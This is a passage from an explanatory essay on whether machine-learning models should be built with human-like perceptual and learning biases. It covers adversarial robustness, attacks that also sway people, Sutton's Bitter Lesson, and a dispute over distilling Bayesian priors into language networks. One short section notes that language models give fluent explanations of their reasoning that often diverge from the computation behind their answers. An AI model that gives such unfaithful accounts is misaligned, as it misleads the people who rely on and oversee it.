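$$c_t = \arccos\left(\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose three consecutive video frames have the representations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The steps between frames are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the angle between these steps is 90 degrees. If the third frame is at (2, 0.2), the second step is (1, 0.2) and the angle is only about 11 degrees. The curvature of the video's representation is the average of these angles over the whole video.

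In ordinary image classifiers, the path a video traced was more curved at the last stage than in the pixels, while in most adversarially trained ones it was straighter. Among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened the path most also did best under one of AutoAttack's four attacks. The robust classifier tested on other videos gave steadier predictions from frame to frame.

But straightness and robustness don't always occur together. Networks that resist image corruptions did not straighten videos the way adversarially trained ones did. A network with the VOneNet front end straightened them at first, then bent them again when the front end added its noise, and switching off the noise only partly fixed this. Some fixed models of early vision, which weren't trained to resist attacks, straightened videos even more than adversarially trained networks did. Adversarial training also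 had little effect on curvature in networks that outline the objects in each frame, a task for which a stable output would be wrong. The study only tested models from 2022 or earlier, so it doesn't show how newer ones behave.

Training on corrupted pictures also seems to produce only a partial match with people. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) measured imbalances in the mistakes of people and networks, such as calling cats dogs more often than dogs cats. People showed weak imbalances across 71% of the pairs of classes. Ordinary networks showed fewer but much stronger ones, because they tended to assign many different pictures to a few classes. Training on noisy or distorted pictures brought the overall imbalance into the human range in two of the three training regimes, but it still affected only 50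 to 58% of the pairs, so the networks' pattern of mistakes differed from people's.

### Small changes also sway people

These comparisons treat human vision as the fixed standard, and so does the definition of an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial changes to pictures that fooled many different networks also influenced people's answers when the pictures were shown only briefly.

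Some of the same researchers later measured the effect more carefully in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). In the first experiment, 38 people saw pictures briefly and chose between the true class and the class the attack targeted. The attack could change each colour value by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, far more than usual. For comparison, they also saw pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, which makes it nearly harmless to networks. The adversarial version raised their error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points, a medium-sized effect with a mean difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The perturbation may have caused part of this effect by hiding important details. In a cat-and-dog version without a time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and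 8.9% of the controls.

Three further experiments, with nearly 1,200 participants, removed the time limit and used changes of 2 to 16. People saw two versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In one experiment, the picture showed neither of the two classes being tested, so the visible object did not help people choose. Both versions had been altered, one towards each class. People still tended to pick the same version as the networks. Across the three experiments, they did so about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and the bias grew with the size of the change.

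These effects are reliable but tiny compared with the effects on networks. A change of 8 can bring an ordinary network's accuracy close to zero. A person shown the same picture still sees the original object, and shows a slight preference only in a forced choice where that object is irrelevant.

Researchers also disagree about whether people can anticipate a network's labels for stranger images, such as patterns of static that the network confidently classifies as an object. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people often can. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely across participants and images. People seemed to be guessing from cues such as colour, and agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled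 for the choice of images and answers. Veerabadran and colleagues' side-by-side tests are less open to this objection, because both versions show the same object and the changes are hard to interpret.

The human standard is therefore somewhat fuzzy. People disagree with each other, as the 81.3% agreement on controversial pictures shows, and they may disagree most on the pictures that are hardest for networks. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) builds on this idea by using pictures near networks' category boundaries to study differences between people. It claims that a modest amount of behavioural data is enough to fit a network to those differences. A model that matched the average person would still give different answers from many individuals on such pictures.

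Measured human robustness is an upper bound, like a network's robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it. Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so every attack on people so far has been designed on a network and then transferred to a person. Attacks transfer better between systems that share more features, which may be why adversarially trained networks are so effective at changing what people see. If so, more human-like models will allow better attacks on people, and human vision may be less robust than it looks today.

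## The case for and against building models to be human-like

Robustness and resemblance to people do not always occur together, so someone who wants a robust model needs a further reason to make it human-like. Supporters have offered several, but opponents answer that human-like features could make a model less accurate, harder to test or too easy to trust.

### Every defence relies on human judgment

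Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that adversarial examples are designed only to make networks disagree with people. To defend against them, a developer has to decide which changes to an input should not affect the label, and only human judgment can settle that. Ilyas and colleagues accordingly treat robust training as a prior over features. On this argument, every defence includes human priors, and developers can choose only how much human judgment to include.

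The conclusion is true, but it doesn't favour imitating people. Setting an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 requires no data on how people see, and the network can still use any feature that survives changes within that limit. The argument is stronger against the idea that a technical defence is neutral. Even that limit can be wrong, because people no longer see the original object in some CIFAR-10 pictures attacked within it.

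### Attacks that nobody specified

Some attacks fall outside the usual limits because they change a few pixels a lot, so a defence against tiny changes to every pixel may not stop them. Buckner describes decals that made a recognition system read a stop sign as a yield sign, and patterned glasses that made face-recognition software identify a woman as a male colleague 88% of the time. Neither fools people. A model that used only the features people use would ignore whatever people ignore, including changes that no developer had thought of. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hoped that their eye-inspired defence would work in roughly this way.

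The reasoning is sound, but nobody has built such a model. Existing human-like models resemble people only on average, which doesn't guarantee robustness, because an attacker needs just one feature that the network uses and people don't. Adversarial training also leaves models open to some attacks, as the repeated defeats of defended Go programs showed, so the idea still deserves testing. A fair test would keep one kind of attack, such as stickers, out of development, then use it to compare a human-like model with an adversarially trained one of equal clean accuracy.

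### Errors that people can anticipate

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for AI that reasons as its users would with enough time and information, and that reports its reasoning faithfully. Human-like reasoning should make a system easier to oversee when the stakes are high, because overseers need to predict where the system will fail and probably find familiar reasoning easier to follow.

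In one survey, 150 people in the United States compared three imaginary systems of equal accuracy. The first reasoned as a thoughtful person would, the second reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and both explained their reasoning accurately. The third could not explain its reasoning. Most people preferred the human-like system in 5 of 16 areas, including bail decisions, military targeting and the allocation of medical resources. Respondents were least likely to care which system was used for predicting the weather or scheduling meetings.

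The survey measured what people want, not whether they would oversee a human-like system better. Although 86.6% could imagine preferring the human-like system, a single imaginable case was enough to count. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether familiar reasoning makes explanations easier to understand. In more detailed questions about self-driving cars and kidney transplants, the three most popular options were all easy to understand, but one used unfamiliar reasoning, so clarity may matter more than resemblance to human reasoning.

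A person who reasons like the system may also make the same errors. Suppose a doctor and a model each miss 10% of tumours. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same tumours. Keswani and colleagues concede that a model with unfamiliar reasoning can catch human errors, although they also cite evidence against a benefit for teams of people and AI. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model whose errors people can predict and one that corrects human errors.

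### Learning values as people do

Some AI safety researchers hope that human-like learning would help with more than perception. If they understood how people learn trust, honesty and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), they might be able to get future AI systems to learn the same things, according to Shallow Review's *Human inductive biases*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research. The entry estimates that the equivalent of about four people work on this full time.

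The argument also depends on the premise that the biases that help people acquire values would have the same effect in a machine trained very differently. There is little evidence for this yet. AligNet, which the catalogue lists among the agenda's results, was tested on visual similarity and classification, not on values. People with ordinary human learning biases also learn to lie, so the biases alone do not guarantee honesty. An informative first experiment would test whether a model with a human-like bias learns honest behaviour from fewer examples than an otherwise identical model without it.

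Being human-like and doing what people want are also different goals, and training a model to give the responses people prefer can make it a worse model of people. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compares training that favours preferred responses with training that gives the same human-written responses equal weight. Optimising for preferences reduced the range of human behaviour the model covered.

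### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The main argument against human-like priors is that a model that cannot use non-robust features loses predictive information and may become less accurate. This argument draws on the same experiments that Ilyas and colleagues used to argue for human-like priors. Communications of the ACM describes work at Carnegie Mellon University in which filtering out fine detail made networks perform worse.

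Building models to be human-like could also prevent scientific discoveries. Buckner gives the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold. In its first competition, it beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later work suggested that networks may succeed at this task by detecting "interaction fingerprints", patterns spread along the whole protein chain. Buckner speculates that these are like non-robust features, because they are predictive, complex and hard for people to understand. If so, a prior that limited the network to familiar features might have prevented the advance.

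The comparison conflates robustness with familiarity to people. A pattern can be unfamiliar to people and still survive small changes to the input, which would make it robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Adversarial training can keep such a pattern, while a strict human-like prior would discard it. The possible loss of discoveries is therefore a stronger objection to copying people than to robust training. Making models more human-like does not always reduce accuracy, since neural harmonization made several networks both more human-like and more accurate.

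### Human faults

People also see illusions and hold prejudices, and a model trained to match them may acquire both. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) argues more broadly that systems which learn from data inherit human bias, prejudice and deception. Even in simple perception, people may not share a single standard for a model to copy. Buckner recalls an online dispute over a photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold, because they unconsciously made different assumptions about the lighting.

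Developers can reply that they don't have to copy every human bias. Training a network to use shape does not make it prejudiced, and ordinary training data still contains prejudice when developers leave out human-like priors. However, choosing the good biases requires a standard other than resemblance to people. Choosing is also harder when a model learns from a large set of human judgments, as AligNet does, because it learns useful and harmful tendencies together. Human-likeness is therefore better understood as a source of biases worth trying than as a goal.

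### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that building in human knowledge is a poor long-term strategy. In several fields, he says, systems built on researchers' knowledge improved at first, but progress then leveled off and general methods that used far more computation overtook them. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, Sutton concludes that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, which can make use of any amount of it.

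In chess, a program that relied on deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn their own features replaced programs designed to look for edges and simple solid shapes. By this reasoning, larger networks with more training data will eventually overtake those with a simulated visual cortex or human-like attention.

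Sutton's account of vision contains an important exception, because modern networks still use "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is a built-in bias partly inspired by the anatomy of the visual cortex, and it has worked very well. Sutton also accepts that human knowledge and general methods need not conflict in principle, although they compete for researchers' time. He mainly criticizes hand-built theories of how people think, whereas neural guidance and AligNet learn from measurements of people, so they could improve as researchers collect more data.

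The historical examples also concern average performance, not performance against an attacker. KataGo combines search with learning, as Sutton recommends, and still loses to a strategy that amateurs can learn. These losses do not favour human-like priors either, because adversarial training is also a general method that combines search with learning. Sutton's lesson gives a fairly good reason to expect general methods to stay ahead on robustness, but it does not show that they will reach the human level.

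Other critics question how widely the lesson applies. TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) objects that the success of search in chess distracted researchers from asking how people play so well while examining so few moves. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems resemble the ones that search and learning have solved, and what to do about the rest. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) claims in its title that built-in biases can be useful, but it acknowledges that matching a training method or architecture to a dataset remains largely trial and error. A developer who rejects Sutton's advice therefore still has to work out which bias to build in.

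### A target that others can test

A security claim is worth little unless other people can try to break it. A technical defence specifies a norm and an ε, so anyone can attack the model within those limits. There is no single test for being "human-like", and the available tests give conflicting results. For example, a network can score well on shape bias but badly on matching brain recordings. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept human vision as a source of ideas for defences, but not as evidence that those defences work.

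This argument is strong when applied to evidence of robustness but weak when applied to model design. A developer can train a network on brain recordings and then report its accuracy under attacks up to a stated size ε, as Shao and colleagues did. A precise target can also be the wrong one. For example, a certificate that covers only tiny changes to an image doesn't protect against an attacker who uses a sticker. Anyone who claims that a human-like model is secure still has to state which attacks it should withstand and test it against them.

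### Trust based on resemblance

People tend to trust a system that seems to think as they do. If the resemblance is superficial, a human-like model could gain trust without becoming more reliable. Several findings that Keswani and colleagues cite in support of human-like reasoning also support this worry, because in each case trust depended on what people believed about the system's reasoning, and those beliefs could be false. Dermatologists trusted an AI system for detecting melanoma more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. Military triage experts were more willing to delegate decisions to an AI system if they thought it made decisions as they would. Users more readily forgave a system's errors when they believed it followed sound ethical principles.

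Keswani and colleagues would answer that they also require explanations to be faithful. But they call the difficulty of verifying explanations a central limitation of current alignment methods, and they report that researchers have tested fewer than 1% of explanation methods for whether people understand them. Until such checks improve, it is safer to establish that an explanation is faithful before making it look more human. Otherwise users might, for example, trust Knights's tuned transformer more because of its attention maps, although its answers hardly changed.

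### Signal, noise and artefacts

Buckner proposes that a pattern people cannot recognise may be an artefact, meaning a systematic pattern that comes from the interaction between the world and the instrument that measures it. Participants in this dispute often assume instead that such a pattern must be either meaningless noise or a real property of the world. An artefact can be useful for prediction, but people can easily misinterpret it.

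A lens flare is a simple example. It gives information about the position and brightness of a light, but the streaks and circles in the photograph depend on the lens. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably set off a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance in vision. On sunny days, the aura perfectly predicted that Buckner was cycling through that forest, but it was not a property of the forest.

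An artefact can become good evidence once people understand it. A train's horn seems to change pitch as the train passes, which could mislead a listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect, but weather forecasters use the same effect to measure speed.

The example closest to machine learning is the Gibbs phenomenon. Suppose a signal switches between −1 and 1, completing one cycle each second. Adding n smooth waves approximates it:

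$$S_n(t)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin\left(2\pi(2k-1)t\right)}{2k-1}$$

With five waves, the sum overshoots to about 1.18, peaking 0.05 seconds after the upward jump. With 125 waves, the peak comes only 0.002 seconds after the jump, but its height is still about 1.18. Adding waves therefore makes the peak a more precise marker of when the jump occurs, but the peak still exceeds the signal's value by about 18%.

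In Buckner's example of heart recordings, the overshoot could help a doctor separate the phases of a heartbeat, but using its height to calibrate a pacemaker could be a serious mistake. Whether to remove the overshoot therefore depends on what the recording is for.

### Why familiarity is not enough

Buckner connects the problem of inductive bias to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The word "grue" means green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue".

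W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped people to notice properties that helped their ancestors survive. That gives some reason to trust human judgments of similarity about ordinary objects, but much less reason to trust them about protein folding, which never affected anyone's survival in a way they could perceive. Quine expected mature sciences to replace everyday ideas of similarity.

A pattern that is unfamiliar to people may still be real rather than an artefact. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three, so a bird may see strong contrasts in another bird's plumage where a person sees a uniform dark patch. Those contrasts are real, and they may explain a mating display that puzzles human observers.

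### Choosing which features to keep

Buckner argues that researchers should sort a network's features rather than trust or discard all the ones that people find inscrutable. They first separate features that predict reliably from those that don't, and then familiar features from inscrutable ones. Among the inscrutable but predictive features, they try to distinguish artefacts from patterns that exist independently of the network. Artefacts deserve more suspicion until someone understands how they arise.

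To make these distinctions, Buckner recommends several kinds of work:

- **Classifying the features.** Researchers can replace the mixed features that Goh described with their useful parts. Other features combine many weak signals and may be worth keeping.
- **Comparing different methods.** If networks with different designs and training methods all find a pattern in the same data, it is less likely to be an artefact of one method. Researchers need to know which design choices produce artefacts, or they may vary the wrong ones.
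- **Intervening.** Medicine might stop the migraine aura, but it would not change the forest. If altering an interaction fingerprint reliably produced a predicted protein fold, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint was not just an artefact.

Buckner also argues that an explanation can be valuable even if it gives people no feeling of understanding, because precision, accuracy and agreement with other theories can partly compensate.

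A later study by Li and colleagues of networks trained without labels suggests that many non-robust features depend on the training task, as artefacts would. Another, by Crawford and colleagues, found features in separately trained copies of a network. This is only weak evidence that the features are not artefacts, because copies with the same design and training data would probably produce the same artefacts.

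Buckner's position is more convincing than either extreme, but it works better for science than for security. Understanding where a pattern comes from does not prevent an attacker from changing it. A developer who expects attacks therefore has to ask both whether a feature is real and how easily someone could manipulate it.

### A road-sign reader and a medical scanner

The choice depends on what makes an answer correct and who might interfere with the picture. Two applications show the difference.

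| | Reading road signs | Diagnosing disease from scans |
|---|---|---|
| What makes an answer correct | What drivers take the sign to mean | Whether the patient has the disease |
| Possible value of a pattern people cannot see | Very little, since designers made signs for people | An unknown indication of disease |
| Who can alter the input | Anyone who can reach the sign | Mainly people who handle the scan or its data |
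| What to do with an unfamiliar pattern | Usually discard it | Test it on other scanners and hospitals, and against later outcomes |

Human-like features are a sensible aim for the sign reader because people decide what signs mean. For the scanner, doctors' judgments are an imperfect guide to the disease, so restricting the model to features that doctors recognise could discard the most useful ones. But an unfamiliar pattern could also be an artefact of the hospital's equipment, like the metal token that helped a network predict pneumonia, so it has to pass the tests first.

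The two-feature example from earlier can put numbers on the choice. Dropping the fragile feature cost 14.6 percentage points of clean accuracy and gained 71.2 points under attack. If p is the share of inputs that someone attacks, and an error under attack costs c times as much as an ordinary error, the fragile feature is worth keeping when

$$14.6\,(1-p) > 71.2\,c\,p$$

If all errors are equally harmful, this holds as long as attackers alter fewer than about 17% of inputs. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as any other, the limit falls to about 0.2%. A hospital with well-protected scans might reasonably keep the feature, while a carmaker probably should not.

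Medical AI can also face attackers. *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (Slee, 2019) discusses a warning that physicians might manipulate the inputs to these systems. Slee replies that such manipulation can resemble the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and that the proposed countermeasures may do more harm than good. Deciding who counts as an attacker can therefore require human judgment.

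### From pictures to language

Most of the evidence on human-like priors comes from images, and only part of it carries over to language models. Text has no natural equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attack may change each pixel, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. A developer therefore needs human judgment about meaning to specify which changes a language model should ignore. This strengthens the argument that every defence relies on people, but it also means that robust accuracy on images at ε = 8/255 does not predict how a language model will respond to a hostile prompt.

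Language models also start closer to people in one respect, because they learn from text that people wrote. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that they have inductive biases suited to the structure of language, but does not claim that they share all human biases. It cites an experiment in which every artificial, "impossible" variant of English was harder for models to learn than English.

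The worry about misplaced trust is probably the one that applies best to language models. A model can describe its reasoning in fluent, familiar terms, which can make the process look much more human than it is. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that these descriptions often diverge from the computation that produced the answer.

### Distilling a prior into a language network

Researchers have also tried to give language networks human-like biases. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) aimed to combine a neural network's flexibility with a Bayesian model's ability to learn from few examples.

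They began with a Bayesian model that assigns a probability to each possible formal language. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The model builds rules from simple operations such as joining and repeating, and it gives higher probability to languages that need fewer operations. This gives it a bias toward simple rules.

The researchers then drew many languages from this model and used them for meta-learning, in which a network learns how to learn new tasks. In each round, they trained a temporary copy of the network on one language, tested the copy on new strings from that language, and adjusted the original network's starting weights. With only one training step for the copy, the procedure is

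$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla L_{\text{test}}(\theta')$$

Here θ is the original weights, θ′ is the copy's weights after training, and α and β are the step sizes. The original network gradually acquires starting weights from which it can quickly learn languages of this kind.

The researchers tested the meta-trained network on 56 formal languages held out of the meta-learning. It needed about as few examples as a Bayesian learner, while an otherwise identical network without meta-learning needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network learned each language in at most 2.5 minutes, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

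Next, they trained the network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing among, so lower is better. With all the data, the distilled prior lowered perplexity by only 0.4%, from 19.75 to 19.67. The prior helped most in a small network trained on one thirty-second of the data, where it lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. It also usually helped with sentences that repeat a structure several times, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". That fits the bias, because repetition was one of its basic operations.

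These experiments tested learning from little data and generalisation to sentence types that were rare in training. They included no adversarial attacks, so they don't show whether the prior makes a language model more robust to them. The method also worked less well on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, than on the older type of network that McCoy and Griffiths used.

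### Did the network acquire a prior?

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* that distilling a prior into a network only gives it a good starting point. The influence of a starting point can fade during learning, whereas a Bayesian prior continues to influence learning throughout.

A hypothetical model with one adjustable number shows how a meta-learned starting value differs from a Bayesian prior. Suppose the correct value is 5, but 9 fits the few training examples best. Meta-learning has set the starting value to 4, and each training step moves the number a tenth of the remaining distance to 9. The number is about 5.4 after three steps, close to the correct value, but almost 9 after 50. A Bayesian learner with a prior centred on 4, weighted three times as heavily as the data, settles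 at (9 + 3 × 4)/4 = 5.25, however long it trains.

McCoy and Griffiths trained their network on each small set of strings for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 more, the network overfitted on all 56 languages, more obviously on some than on others. They also criticised the original score for considering only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. One test language consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network had a perfect score, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As. The Bayesian learner found the actual rule, which works for any number.

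Reaching 38 after seeing at most 16 takes more than memorising whole strings, but it is not counting. The criticism is persuasive about the formal languages but does little to undermine the gains on repeated structures in English. A separate comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, disputes the English results too and concludes that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English. The exchange also exposes a difficulty for the wider case for human-like models, because researchers have to show that a network has a human-like prior before they can credit that prior with a benefit.

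Other recent attempts have had mixed results. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a bias based on linguistics made training 29% more efficient, but an artificial language of interleaved brackets gave the same gain. The linguistic bias did not improve the final score on a grammar test (0.755 with it, 0.758 without). The paper tests robustness by replacing meaningful words with nonsense ones, which is closer to a test on shifted data than to an adversarial attack.

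*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested whether cognitively motivated biases help models learn rules for which children hear little direct evidence. The biases improved the models' general grammatical ability but did not help them learn those rules. Variety in the training data may matter as much as a built-in bias. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) cites work in which transformers trained on varied data learned a rule that worked in new situations, while those trained on less varied data learned a shortcut based on position.
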